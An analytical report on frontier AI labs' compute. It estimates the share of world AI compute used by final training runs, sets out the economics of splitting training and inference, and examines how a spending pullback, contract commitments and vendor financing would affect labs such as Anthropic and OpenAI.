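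The size of an actual run can replace that assumption. In the same projection, a year's notable models together need about five times the compute of the largest one. GPT-6 Astra used about 100,000 Blackwell chips, or 250,000 H100-equivalents, for perhaps 90–120 days. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, finds that the world's AI compute grew 2.6-fold in a year, and *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) gives the period as the second quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026. At that rate, the 16 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025 would have grown to about 25 million by mid-2026. Astra then took 0.25–0.33% of a year's chip time, and five times that, for all the year's notable models, is 1.3–1.7%. If post-training doubled the length of the run, the total could be as high as 3.3%.

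This last estimate would be too low if Anthropic or Google did a larger run in 2026 without saying so. The ratio of five is also based mostly on models from before the present boom. Still, the estimate uses none of the three factors in the formula, and it falls at the bottom of the same range. For final runs alone, 2–4% looks more likely than 4–8%.

### Why inference can take most of the world's AI compute

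Labs spend most of their compute on research, but estimates differ on whether inference already takes the larger share across the industry. Futurum Group's *Inference Climbs to 71.7% of AI Platforms Infrastructure Spend by 2030* (2026) puts inference at 58.6% of infrastructure spending in 2025. McKinsey's *The future AI workload* projects that inference will overtake training only by 2030. It estimates that training used 23.1 gigawatts of data centre capacity in 2025 and inference 20.9. By 2030, training would need 62.2 gigawatts and inference 93.3, or 60% of the AI total.

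These claims are about the whole industry, and the labs are less than half of it. Suppose the world has 100 units of AI compute. The frontier labs use 40, 24 for research and 16 for inference. Everyone else uses 60, including 45 for inference, because most companies run models far more than they develop them. Inference then totals 61 units worldwide, even though the labs use 60% of their own compute for research. The labs' final training runs might use 4 of the 24 research units.

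Sources also use "training" to mean different things. McKinsey's 23.1 gigawatts for training is more than the 15 gigawatts that Dean estimated for all the world's AI data centres in 2025, so McKinsey must count a much wider set of machines as AI. Its training category must include experiments and the training of recommendation systems, and perhaps much else. Using the 23.1 gigawatts as the figure for frontier training runs would overstate their size by a factor of ten or more.

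Futurum Group's percentage is based on spending on managed services, $23.1 billion for inference and $16.3 billion for training. The total of $39.4 billion is small compared with the industry's spending on data centres, and it probably leaves out most of the compute that Google and Meta use themselves. The percentage therefore gives some indication of what cloud customers are buying but little of how the world's chips are used.

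### Is the share rising?

The labs' share of world compute almost certainly rose in 2025. Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2024 add up to about 1.5 million H100-equivalents for the five labs, so their compute roughly quadrupled in a year while the world's tripled. Assuming chips enter use one quarter after they are sold, the labs' share rose from about 27% to 38%. The size of the rise is less certain, mainly because the 2024 figures for DeepMind and Meta are especially rough. DeepMind's estimate alone ranges from 214,000 to 775,000 H100-equivalents. If the five labs' true total for 2024 was near 1.9 million, their compute grew only slightly faster than everyone else's.

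Worldwide growth in the new capacity sold each quarter has slowed from roughly sixfold in 2023 to about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI, but the amounts are still large. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, more than OpenAI was using in total nine months earlier.

OpenAI and Anthropic are growing faster than that. OpenAI planned to triple its spending on compute in 2026, and each dollar now buys more compute than before. If the two labs' compute grows three- to fourfold in 2026 and everyone else's grows 2.6-fold, the five labs will have 40–44% of the world's compute at the end of the year. Deals between the five labs don't change their combined share. When Anthropic rented all of Colossus 1 from SpaceX in May, about 280,000 H100-equivalents moved from one frontier lab to another.

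A lab's share of world compute can grow without its final training runs taking a larger share. At the end of 2024, OpenAI had about 7.2% of the world's working AI compute and used 74% of it for research, which was 5.3% of the world total. A year later it had 10.9% and used half of it for research, or 5.4% of the world total, so nearly all of the gain went to inference. If final runs stayed at 9.6% of research compute, they took about 0.5% of world compute in both years. That percentage probably fell in 2025, in which case they took less that year. Anthropic's final runs may have taken a larger share of world compute in 2025, since the company's share of the total nearly doubled and its research spending held up.

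Individual runs show no clear rise either. The table compares the largest runs with all the chip time available worldwide over a year. The world figures are extrapolations from 16 million at the end of 2025, with threefold growth a year before that date and 2.6-fold growth a year after it.

| Run | H100-equivalent hours | World AI compute at the time | Share of a year's chip time |
|---|---|---|---|
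| GPT-4.5 (2024) | 185 million | 3 million | 0.7% |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 246–562 million | 7 million | 0.4–0.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | 540–720 million | 25 million | 0.25–0.33% |
| A run on 400,000 Blackwell chips (early 2027, if it happens) | 2.2–2.9 billion | 42 million | 0.6–0.8% |

Astra's figure could be twice as high, level with GPT-4.5's, if post-training took as long as pretraining. So the largest run's share has stayed flat or fallen since 2024, and a run on all 400,000 chips would only return it to its 2024 level.

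This can be reconciled with the fivefold yearly growth in training compute since 2020, because part of that growth came from longer runs. Frontier runs have been getting about 1.4 times longer each year, according to Epoch AI, so the computing power in use at any moment grew only about 3.6-fold a year. That is barely faster than the world's supply, which Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Epoch AI also thinks that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, and on the current trend they would reach that length around 2027. After that, the largest run could gain share only by using more of the world's chips at once.

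A training run at a single site can use only a small share of the world's AI chips. In June 2025 the largest AI data centre had about 300,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI, or about 3% of the roughly 9 million in operation worldwide. The record for the largest site has doubled every seven months, the same pace as Emberson's figure for the world's total capacity, so the most a single-site run can use has stayed at about 3%. A lab could exceed that share only by training across several sites.

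Customer demand has the opposite effect. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year and the world's capacity to produce them 3.4-fold, though it stresses that the demand figure is uncertain. For agents' work, in which a model handles long tasks with a lot of text in memory, Li estimates that newer chips helped capacity grow 4.6-fold in the latest year, which is still less than half the tenfold estimate for demand.

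In 2025, Epoch AI's median projection was that training runs would use about 50 of the world's 100 gigawatts of AI power by 2030. To go from a few per cent to half in four years, training would have to grow far faster than it has at any time since early 2025. Current evidence suggests that the frontier labs are using a growing share of the world's AI compute, with most of the increase going to experiments and customers, while the share going to final runs has stayed about the same or shrunk.

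## Whether labs would protect training when compute is scarce

Final training runs take only a few per cent of the world's AI compute, so in a pullback labs could cut plenty of other work first, though each lab would have to choose to do so. The theory of that choice starts from the fact that compute spent on training a model can partly substitute for compute spent on running it, and vice versa.

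### Splitting compute between training and inference

A lab can reach a given quality of answer either by training its model more or by training it less and having it do more work on each question (inference), for instance by writing out its reasoning or making many attempts and keeping the best. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* argues that a lab should use similar amounts of compute for training and inference. Suppose a lab uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for inference, and that ten times as much training would let it serve customers equally well with a tenth of the inference. It could then use 10 units for each, cutting its total from 101 units to 20.

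In a later article, Epoch AI puts the trade-off into a formula:

**output is proportional to I × Tᶜ**

*I* is inference compute, *T* is training compute, and output is useful work, such as lines of code of a given quality. Doubling *I* doubles output, because the lab can run twice as many copies of the same model. The exponent *c* is the rate at which training compute substitutes for inference compute, so a lab that uses 1% more training compute needs about *c*% less inference compute for the same output.

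To find the best split of a fixed total, imagine moving a small amount of compute, *d*, from inference to training. Output falls by the fraction *d/I* because the lab runs fewer copies, and rises by the fraction *c × d/T* because each copy is better. The lab should keep moving compute until the gain equals the loss, which happens when *T = c × I*. Therefore

**training's share of compute = c ÷ (1 + c)**

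Training gets half of the compute if 1% more training compute saves 1% of inference compute (*c* = 1), two-thirds if it saves 2%, and one-third if it saves 0.5%.

Epoch AI takes its evidence on *c* from a 2023 survey by Villalobos and Atkinson, which estimates how far various techniques can stretch the trade. Those estimates give a rough *c* for each technique:

| Technique | Training compute varies up to | Inference compute varies up to | c | Best training share |
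|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training a smaller model on more text | 16-fold | 5-fold | 0.6 | 37% |
| Searching many moves ahead in games | 40-fold | 40-fold | 1.0 | 50% |
| Many attempts, expensive to check | 10-fold | 28-fold | 1.45 | 59% |
| Many attempts, cheap to check | 1,000-fold | 1,000,000-fold | 2.0 | 67% |

The techniques are very different, but the best share only ranges from about a third to two-thirds. For training and inference to differ tenfold, *c* would have to be 0.1 or 10, and nothing in the survey comes close. OpenAI's even split in 2025 and Anthropic's research share of roughly 60–66% both fit the range of one-third to two-thirds. This is only mild support for the theory, because many other splits would fit too.

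The fit also depends on counting all research compute as training. OpenAI's final runs cost about $0.5 billion in 2024, compared with $1.8 billion for inference, so counting them alone would imply a *c* of less than 0.3. Counting experiments is reasonable, because they also improve a model for a given cost of running it. But the theory then applies to the whole research budget and doesn't predict how much of it goes to the final run.

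The formula for the share doesn't depend on total compute, so a lab that follows it and loses 30% of its compute will cut research and inference by 30% each. If *c* is 1 and the lab starts with 50 units for each, each falls to 35, and output falls to 49% of its original level. If the lab instead keeps research at 50, inference falls to 20 and output to 40%. The gap is much smaller after a 10% cut, when output is 81% if the lab cuts both equally and 80% if it fully protects research.

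Epoch AI points out several simplifications in the theory. A lab with enormous inference costs may run out of known techniques for reducing them through more training. Compute also gets cheaper over time, which favours spending on inference because it comes after training. And the theory assumes that a lab knows how much customers will want, which it doesn't.

After a sudden cut in compute, a lab could stop all research without immediately reducing its output, because it trained its current models months ago. The harm would come later, when rivals release better models. A lab that needs money this quarter will lean further towards inference than the formula implies, since the formula describes a lab that can plan both research and inference in advance.

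### How Amodei says labs choose

Dario Amodei thinks labs have less choice than this suggests. In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said a lab decides how much compute to buy a year or two ahead, and customer demand then determines the split between research and inference.

His example is a lab that pays $100 billion a year for compute. Half goes to inference, which brings in $150 billion, and half to training, so the lab makes a profit of $50 billion. The first and last rows below extend his example by assuming the same $3 of revenue for every dollar of inference:

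| Demand | Inference | Left for research | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower than expected | $30 billion | $70 billion | $90 billion | –$10 billion |
| As expected | $50 billion | $50 billion | $150 billion | $50 billion |
| Higher than expected | $70 billion | $30 billion | $210 billion | $110 billion |

In this account, research has the least compute when demand is strong. When demand is weaker than expected, the lab has spare chips and can use them to train stronger models, but it loses money and then struggles to raise funds and buy compute for the following year. A pullback that began with weak revenue could therefore give research more chips at first and fewer later.

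Amodei expects the target share to stay around half. A lab needs revenue from customers to buy more compute, but it would fall behind and lose those customers if it stopped training. Returns to training are roughly logarithmic, so each doubling of compute yields about the same improvement. Raising research from 50% to 70% of compute makes it only 1.4 times as large, and Amodei thinks the extra $20 billion might do more good in inference or in hiring better engineers. Patel objected that a lab expecting very fast progress should spend more than half and forgo the profit. Amodei replied that returns diminish once a lab is spending $50 billion a year.

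### The case for protecting training

A lab can charge much more than its chips cost only while its model is better than the free ones. In *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, says almost anyone can earn back the usual rent of $10–15 million per megawatt per year by downloading a Chinese model such as Kimi and selling access to it. He says Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million per megawatt. If Anthropic stopped improving its models, competition would push that figure down towards what everyone else earns. In the February interview, Dwarkesh Patel (no relation) guessed that a lab that stopped training would keep its profit for about two months. That is probably too short, since customers take time to switch, but in late 2026 few labs could expect a lead to last a year.

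Final runs are also small enough for a lab to protect. Dylan Patel estimates that a leading lab uses 50% of its compute for research, 10% for development (the runs that produce models) and 40% for inference. Final runs therefore use one-sixth of research and development compute combined, which is within the 10–25% range for companies with published estimates. A lab could free as much compute as its final runs use by cutting its other research by a fifth.

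His figures for Anthropic's Mythos model support the same point for a single run. He says pretraining used less than 200 megawatts for about two months, at a lab with around two gigawatts of capacity. At the usual rent, that much compute would cost at most $330–500 million. The run could not easily have used the lab's whole fleet, because coordinating chips across many sites is hard.

A lab can postpone experiments more easily than a training run already under way. Suppose it has spent $750 million on a run that will cost $1 billion. Stopping the run would save $250 million but leave the lab with a partly trained model it may not be able to sell. Pausing $250 million of experiments would save the same amount, and the lab could resume most of them later. This reason to protect training applies much less to runs that a lab hasn't started.

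### The case against

A lab that needs cash has a reason to cut research before it cuts service to customers. On Dylan Patel's figures, giving up a megawatt of either research or inference saves $10–15 million a year, but giving up inference also loses up to $50 million of revenue. The lab is better off cutting research until the damage to its future models outweighs the revenue it keeps, and a lab close to running out of money may have to cut research even if the later damage is greater.

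A lab dividing scarce research compute may do better to protect its experiments than its final training run. Without experiments to guide that run, it could spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model little better than its last. The closest thing to a direct test is GPT-5, for which OpenAI protected the experiments and accepted a smaller final run, though it was short of time rather than money.

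Logarithmic returns also limit how much a lab loses by shrinking a run. When the largest runs were growing fivefold a year, halving one put a lab about five months behind the trend. That delay could lose it customers to a rival, but if every lab halved its runs at the same time, none would fall behind the others. An industry-wide pullback therefore threatens a lab's position less than a shortage at that lab alone, and gives the lab less reason to protect its largest run above all else.

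Investors may also object to research spending that brings in no revenue that year. Dwarkesh Patel imagines a lab at the end of 2027 with 20 gigawatts, each able to earn $100 billion a year from customers. Raising training from 60% to 70% of its compute would mean giving up $200 billion a year in revenue. Dylan Patel thinks the labs would do it anyway, because their executives and boards would rather build far more capable AI than pay dividends. He expects inference to take a shrinking share of the labs' compute, which he admits is an unusual view.

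He argues that this has already begun. Anthropic was adding more compute every month in mid-2026, but its monthly revenue gains had levelled off, so he concludes that more of the new compute must be going to research. Revenue gains can also level off for other reasons, such as stronger competition or a decision to hold back the best model. He says both leading labs had made that decision. Anthropic's accounts are also inconclusive. Its revenue per dollar of compute fell between the second and third quarters, as his argument implies. But if its short-term rentals cost twice as much as long-term ones, at long-term prices the figure would have risen from $2.08 to about $2.30.

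In October 2026, Alphabet reported *free cash flow*, the cash left after expenses and investment, of minus $9.1 billion, and its shares fell by more than 10% in after-hours trading. Meta's free cash flow had also turned negative, and its shares fell by about 7% the next day, according to *Microsoft’s profit jumps 32% despite big increase in spending* (Martin, 2026). Microsoft also spent heavily but had $18.6 billion of free cash flow, and its shares rose. In these three cases, investors seem to have minded the shortage of cash more than the spending itself, though share prices can move for many reasons on a single day.

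### What companies have done when short of chips

Microsoft is not one of the five frontier labs, but it has explained its priorities more openly than any of them. On its January 2026 earnings call, Amy Hood said that new AI chips go first to Microsoft's own Copilot products, then to research and development, and the remainder to customers of its cloud service, Azure. Microsoft chose to give up some cloud sales and keep its research growing. Azure's revenue grew by 39% in the latest quarter, and Hood said it would have grown by over 40% if Azure had received all the AI chips that came online in the previous two quarters.

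The choice seems to have been deliberate and lasting. In October 2025 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said the company had turned down some business because it had to fund its own research and models, according to CRN Asia's *Microsoft Q1 earnings*. *Nadella sets a condition for the AI boom on CNN* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that executives told Business Insider in July 2026 that Copilot still came before Azure customers. The company had meanwhile raised its cloud sales quotas by 30%.

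Existing customers with long contracts probably lost little. Hood said that Microsoft had already sold the AI chips in its largest contracts for their entire useful lives, so the shortage would have mainly affected customers who wanted new or extra capacity. A frontier lab that rents under a long contract is similarly protected from its cloud provider's priorities, at least for the chips it has already reserved.

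Computer Weekly's *Azure customers up in arms over ‘full’ UK South region* reports that Microsoft refused capacity to some Azure customers in Britain in April 2026, leaving some halfway through moving their systems. Many suspected that Copilot was the cause. But ordinary processors were among the scarcest items, and one customer heard that Microsoft was moving some of its own services out of the region to make room. The episode is therefore weak evidence that AI research displaced cloud customers.

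Meta favoured its newest lab over its older teams. In October 2025 it cut 600 jobs in its long-standing FAIR research group and in AI product and infrastructure teams, but spared TBD Lab, where many of its expensive new recruits worked. The older teams had been competing for compute, according to Reporter.gr's *Meta*. In January 2026 Meta set up a division called Meta Compute to build data centres on a huge scale. It laid off staff the same week, most heavily in virtual reality, according to cash.ch's *Meta bündelt Aufbau von KI-Infrastruktur*. In July SemiAnalysis wrote that most of Meta's added capacity was still going to Meta Superintelligence Labs.

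There is no sign that Meta took chips away from advertising, which earns its money. SemiAnalysis believes Meta wants to make its ad recommendation systems more than ten times as complex, which would take much more compute. Meta cut staff costs and gave its frontier lab most of the added compute. It could do this without taking chips from advertising because its fleet was growing. If the fleet stopped growing, more compute for the lab would have to come from the recommendation systems, and Meta hasn't had to make that choice.

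The Decoder's *Meta follows SpaceX's playbook and builds a cloud business* reported in July, citing Bloomberg, that Meta also planned to sell spare computing capacity to outside customers. The Decoder takes this as a sign that building better models in-house was no longer attractive enough. SemiAnalysis' account of where the new capacity was going suggests otherwise. Both could be right if Meta was buying more chips than its researchers could use at once.

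SpaceXAI is the best example of a lab putting income ahead of its own training. It rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic, giving up chips equal to almost half of what it was using at the end of 2025. Anthropic pays up to $15 billion a year under the deal, which also covers part of Colossus 2. Including a second contract, with Google, SpaceXAI was selling about $26 billion of capacity a year, according to SemiAnalysis. It had a strong financial incentive to do so. Dylan Patel puts the price at $25–40 million per megawatt, two to three times the usual rent, and says this would pay back the cost of the equipment in about a year.

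SpaceXAI didn't give up training when it sold the use of its older site, however. Epoch AI says the company was planning to expand Colossus 2 to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, more than twice its entire fleet at the end of 2025. SpaceXAI can also get the chips it sold access to back quickly, because either side can cancel the three-year contracts with 90 days' notice, according to *Meta也来卖铲子了！* (听雨, 2026).

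The deal moved compute from a lab that was behind to one that was ahead and could earn more from it. In a shortage, weaker labs' training may therefore be most at risk. If a pullback made chips plentiful, nobody would pay three times the usual rent. SpaceXAI would then have less reason to rent out its chips, but also less income for building the new site.

In spring 2026 Anthropic capped its customers' use at peak hours, and OpenAI responded by saying it would double its own usage limits, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars*. At about the same time, OpenAI told its investors that compute was "now a product constraint", Kim reports in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*. Amodei feared that buying too much compute could bankrupt Anthropic, and Axios says he had signalled that he would rather lose customers for a while.

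The share of Anthropic's compute going to training, research and internal use rose over the year to mid-2026. His account of how labs divide their compute predicts that research should have been squeezed in these months, because demand was far above what Anthropic had planned for. But more efficient serving had freed chips, and Anthropic chose not to use all of them for customers it was turning away. Demand may set an upper limit on how much compute a lab uses for inference, but the lab can choose to use less.

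Axios reports, from a single source, that Anthropic schedules training around peak hours to reduce costs, which gives customers priority at those times. A lab that runs experiments at night can serve more people in the afternoon with the same chips. This works best for small jobs that can stop and start. Pausing a large run for several hours a day would idle much of the equipment reserved for it, unless the lab could quickly switch those chips to inference and back.

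In most of these cases the company put its research ahead of extra sales, but that was easier in 2025 and 2026 than it would be in a pullback. Microsoft and Anthropic had more customers than they could serve, so turning some away slowed their growth but didn't take away income they were relying on. They were also short of chips more than money. Only OpenAI disclosed whether it protected its largest run or just research in general, and with GPT-5 it chose not to put the largest run first.

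Companies that needed savings have tended to cut things other than compute. Microsoft cut about 4,800 jobs in July 2026, including a fifth of its Xbox staff, and closed several game studios, according to Martin. On Microsoft's earnings call that month, Hood said that the company's spending on research compute was still growing while its workforce had shrunk by 2% in a year. Meta's layoffs were reportedly meant to help pay for its data centres. OpenAI and Anthropic have no comparable business outside AI to cut, and savings of this kind are small next to a large compute bill. At $400,000 a year per person, 4,800 jobs come to about $1.9 billion, or 1% of Microsoft's planned capital spending for 2026.

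### Research spending in earlier downturns

Economists have studied what happens to research when money gets tight, though not yet for AI labs. *Cash Holdings and R&D Smoothing* (Brown and Petersen, 2011) examines American firms between 1998 and 2002, when the market for new shares boomed and then collapsed. Young firms had relied on selling shares to pay for research. When the market collapsed, they spent their cash reserves instead, and Brown and Petersen estimate that this reduced the swings in their research spending by about 75%.

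The firms did this because research is expensive to stop and restart. Much of the money pays skilled staff, who take what they know with them if they leave. This reason applies less to compute, since a lab can give up some chips and keep its researchers. But researchers want chips to work with, and Meta promised its recruits plenty of them, so a lab that cut its experiments deeply might lose researchers too.

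A frontier lab would also run through its cash quickly. With a compute bill of nearly $40 billion a year, Anthropic could pay for about three months of compute from a $10 billion reserve. The reserve would last much longer if customers kept paying, so it would matter most if sales fell and investors withdrew at the same time, as roughly happened to many young technology firms after 2000.

*Credit Constraints and the Cyclicality of R&D Investment* (Aghion, Askenazy, Berman and colleagues, 2012) tracks research as a share of investment at about 13,000 French firms from 1994 to 2004. Among firms that could borrow freely, the share rose in bad years, as would be expected if they were protecting research. Among firms that had trouble borrowing, it fell sharply in recessions and didn't recover as strongly afterwards.

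Google and Meta have long resembled the first group, with large advertising profits that can fund research through a bad year. OpenAI and Anthropic are closer to the second because they depend more on outside money to grow. The difference has narrowed now that Alphabet and Meta are spending more cash than they bring in, although both could restore their cash flow by building fewer data centres. Both studies also measure total research spending, which a lab could keep steady while making its final run smaller.

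## How a spending pullback would reach the labs

AI spending could fall because cloud companies order fewer chips, because investors and lenders stop funding the labs, or because customers spend less on AI than the labs planned for. Each would affect a lab's training runs differently, and a fall in customers' spending could even free chips for training at first.

| Where the pullback starts | What falls first | When a lab has less compute than it planned | What the lab cuts first |
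|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies order fewer chips | Capacity that nobody has reserved | After about six months for extra chips, and one to two years for new sites | Short-term rentals, which mostly serve customers |
| Investors and lenders stop funding labs | New contracts | After one to three years, depending on the lab's cash | Plans for new sites, then research |
| Customers spend less | Revenue, within weeks | Once its cash runs down | Inference, then research |

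### If cloud companies order fewer chips

If Amazon, Microsoft and Google halved their chip orders while the labs still had plenty of money, the chips already in data centres would keep working. Most are new enough to last until 2030 or later.

New capacity would also keep arriving for a while. Epoch AI estimates that renting a few thousand chips takes almost no time, buying tens of thousands takes about half a year, and building a data centre takes one to two years. A new chip factory takes four or five years. The same delays would slow a recovery. A cloud company that stopped building in 2027 and resumed in 2028 couldn't open many new sites before 2029 or 2030.

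Anthropic usually books its compute 12–18 months ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. It aims to double its capacity in 2027, Muppidi and Huang report. If orders collapsed in December 2026, most of the compute Anthropic had already booked should still arrive, and the company would start to run short between the end of 2027 and the middle of 2028.

Cloud companies would also have good reason to supply the labs first. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle had about $2 trillion of signed but undelivered cloud contracts in spring 2026, roughly half of it from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic commits $200 billion to Google Cloud over five years*. The shortage would mainly affect buyers without reservations. This sometimes includes the labs, since half of Anthropic's third-quarter compute bill was for chips it rented at short notice.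 Those rentals would cost even more if fewer chips were available, and Anthropic would have to limit its customers' use or take chips from experiments.

A contract doesn't guarantee that the chips will arrive. The cloud firm Nscale, for example, can bill Anthropic only for capacity it has delivered, and Anthropic can leave if Nscale misses its targets. Those terms protect Anthropic's money, but if Nscale fell short, Anthropic would still lack the capacity it had contracted for.

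A lab with money could also get the chips that the hyperscalers no longer wanted. Anthropic already has a reason to look elsewhere for capacity. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast* reports that Amazon, Google and Microsoft increasingly see it as a competitor and have been unwilling to supply all the capacity it needs. UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity* describes a plan called Anthropic Direct, under which other firms provide the land, power and day-to-day running of a data centre, and Anthropic leases the computing capacity itself. If hyperscalers cut their orders, chipmakers would have more to sell to such projects, perhaps at lower prices. The hyperscalers' capital spending could then fall a long way without any fall in frontier training.

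### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Tom's Hardware adds up the deals named in Anthropic's October prospectus and gets $782–807 billion:

| Supplier | Amount, $ billion | Term | Can Anthropic cancel? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | 161.2 | Five-year leases | No, except on default |
| Google and other TPU providers | 125–150 (estimate) | Delivery 2028–2031 | Not stated |
| SpaceXAI | Up to 120.5 | Into 2029 | Yes, with 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
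| Google | At least 114.5 | To July 2033 | Only for a serious breach by Google |
| Amazon | At least 110 | To April 2036 | Only for a serious breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | At least 44.9 | To May 2033 | Only for a serious breach or undelivered capacity |
| Nscale | Up to 44.6 | Into 2033 | Only for a serious breach or missed targets |
| Lambda | 41.3 | Into 2034 | $34.9 billion of it, if Lambda doesn't secure its site in time; otherwise only for a breach or missed delivery |
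| AMD | More than 20 | From 2027 | Only for a serious breach by AMD |

The amended filing of 2 November gives a different total, $895.4 billion through 2045, and raises the Google minimum to $121.3 billion. It leaves out the estimated TPU purchases and the AMD deal, which have no fixed price. The other deals in the table come to about $640 billion, so roughly $250 billion must be for other agreements. One is probably a $50 billion deal with Fluidstack that Muppidi and Huang mention.

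About $213.8 billion of Anthropic's $895.4 billion in commitments is subject to termination rights or to conditions such as financing, sites and permits, according to Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026). Anthropic could not easily get out of the remaining three-quarters or so. In a pullback, suppliers would find it harder to borrow, so some of the conditional contracts would lapse even if Anthropic still wanted the chips.

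The SpaceXAI contracts give Anthropic the most room to cut. At full delivery they cost about $3.1 billion a month, or $37 billion a year. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five biggest deals with stated amounts will together cost an average of $103 billion a year. Dropping SpaceXAI would reduce that to about $66 billion, just under Anthropic's annualized revenue of $68 billion in the third quarter of 2026. SpaceXAI can cancel on the same terms as Anthropic, so the chips under these contracts are also Anthropic's least secure.

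If Anthropic spends less with Amazon than the agreed minimum, it must pay the difference, according to Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b*. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* reports a similar clause in Google's contract.

Take-or-pay clauses reduce how much a lab saves by cancelling a training run. A lab that pays for chips by the hour saves $1 billion by cancelling a $1 billion run, but one that has already promised to pay for the chips saves almost nothing unless customers or another tenant can use them. A lab with idle chips under such a contract therefore has a strong reason to keep training on them for as long as it can pay the bill.

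### If investors and lenders stop funding the labs

Anthropic had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June 2026, according to its prospectus, as quoted by thezvi. The total was about the same, $132 billion, at the end of September. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* reports that bank credit lines raised its available funds to $146.6 billion. Anthropic then sold about $81 billion of shares when it went public in November, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). If most of the proceeds went to the company, it now has more than $200 billion.

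A lab with that much money could continue a training run even if investors lost interest. It would cut back on new contracts first, because it can't safely promise to pay for chips in 2029 without knowing who will fund it then. It would run short of chips a year or two later, when the ones it didn't order would have arrived.

Anthropic also has the option to borrow another $77 billion from its suppliers Amazon, Broadcom and Google by selling them notes that can convert into shares, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic mum on investment grade as it warns of more debt*. Amazon's part comes in $5 billion instalments as Anthropic reaches targets for computing capacity. Broadcom's part, up to $42 billion for lease payments, normally costs 9% a year. If Anthropic misses its revenue targets, which is when it would be most likely to need the money, the rate rises to 13% and Broadcom can convert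 the notes into shares at a 15% discount.

Some lenders are already cautious. When Anthropic sought buyers for notes without a Broadcom guarantee, some declined because they hadn't seen its finances in detail, according to Semafor's *Anthropic resists sharing financial info with lenders, sources say*. Anthropic still raised the money, at a higher interest rate.

### Who lends and who pays after a default

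Much of the equipment depends on *vendor-supported financing*, in which a supplier guarantees part of a loan that pays for its own products. For the $34.5 billion TPU deal, funds managed by the investment firm Apollo led a group of lenders that included Blackstone and global banks. Epoch AI describes three classes of debt:

| Class | Amount | Interest rate | Broadcom guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
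| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury yields | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |

The lenders pay out the money in about 16 stages as racks of chips arrive, so the debt doesn't grow much faster than the equipment that secures it. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. Sale proceeds go first to the A1 and A2 lenders, and Broadcom covers what they are still owed, up to a reported limit of $29 billion. The B lenders get only what is left, which partly explains why they charge 2.75 points more than the A2 lenders.

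In October, Bank of America, Citi, Morgan Stanley and Blackstone agreed to finance a second purchase, worth $63 billion, according to CNA's *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion*. If Anthropic defaults on this one, Broadcom pays the difference between 72.5% of the outstanding amount and whatever the equipment sells for, up to about $43 billion. For example, if $50 billion were outstanding and the chips sold for $20 billion, Broadcom would pay $16.25 billion and the lenders would lose $13.75 billion.

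Google guarantees part of the rent on the data centres. The developer TeraWulf borrowed $3.2 billion to build at Lake Mariner, one of the five sites, and Fluidstack will rent the finished space for ten years. If Fluidstack stops paying, Google can pay the missed rent and take over the lease, or pay a lump sum towards the debt. The guarantee begins only when the lease does, so until then the lenders depend on TeraWulf to finish the buildings.

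A default can also spread from one contract to others. Anthropic has warned that certain missed payments or other breaches could make a large part of its lease obligations due at once and limit its use of up to $42 billion in financing from Broadcom, according to Business Standard's *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 bn to lease its chips*. A lab a few billion dollars short could then owe far more.

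The chips would still be usable after a default. Broadcom or a buyer would own them or control the lease, and would look for a new customer, quite possibly another frontier lab. Anthropic's next training run might not happen, but the same amount of compute would be available for another company to use.

Other labs could still suffer if the guarantors had to pay. Broadcom could have to pay up to about $72 billion under the two deals, more than half the $115 billion it expects from AI chips in its 2027 financial year. After a loss of that size, it would probably guarantee fewer new loans. Moody's has warned that Broadcom's risk would rise if it supported several such deals in a short time.

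### How OpenAI has trimmed its plans

OpenAI plans to delay its stock-market listing until 2027, so unlike Anthropic, it hasn't had to publish its contracts. Its deals with Oracle, AMD, Broadcom, Nvidia, CoreWeave and the chipmaker Cerebras total more than $1 trillion, according to Exame's *Projeto Stargate, de Trump e big techs, perde força* (2026). The largest is with Oracle, at about $300 billion for 4.5 gigawatts over five years. That is $13.3 billion per gigawatt per year, within the usual range for rents.

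OpenAI had talked of spending $1.4 trillion on infrastructure by the end of the decade, but in early 2026 it cut the figure to about $600 billion (Tangermann, *OpenAI’s Obsession With Data Centers Is Running Into Trouble*). The new figure is smaller than the sum of OpenAI's deals, so some of them must run past 2030 or be conditional, unless OpenAI expects to renegotiate.

The cuts fell on sites that weren't yet running. Clubic's *Stargate perd ses dirigeants et gèle le Royaume-Uni* reports that OpenAI limited its Abilene campus to 1.2 gigawatts instead of 2 and froze a British project for 8,000 chips, attributing the freeze to electricity prices and uncertain copyright law. TechRadar's *Oracle and OpenAI drop plans for mega Stargate AI US data center* reports that OpenAI's Sachin Katti said the company had chosen to put the extra Abilene capacity elsewhere. Microsoft took over the space.

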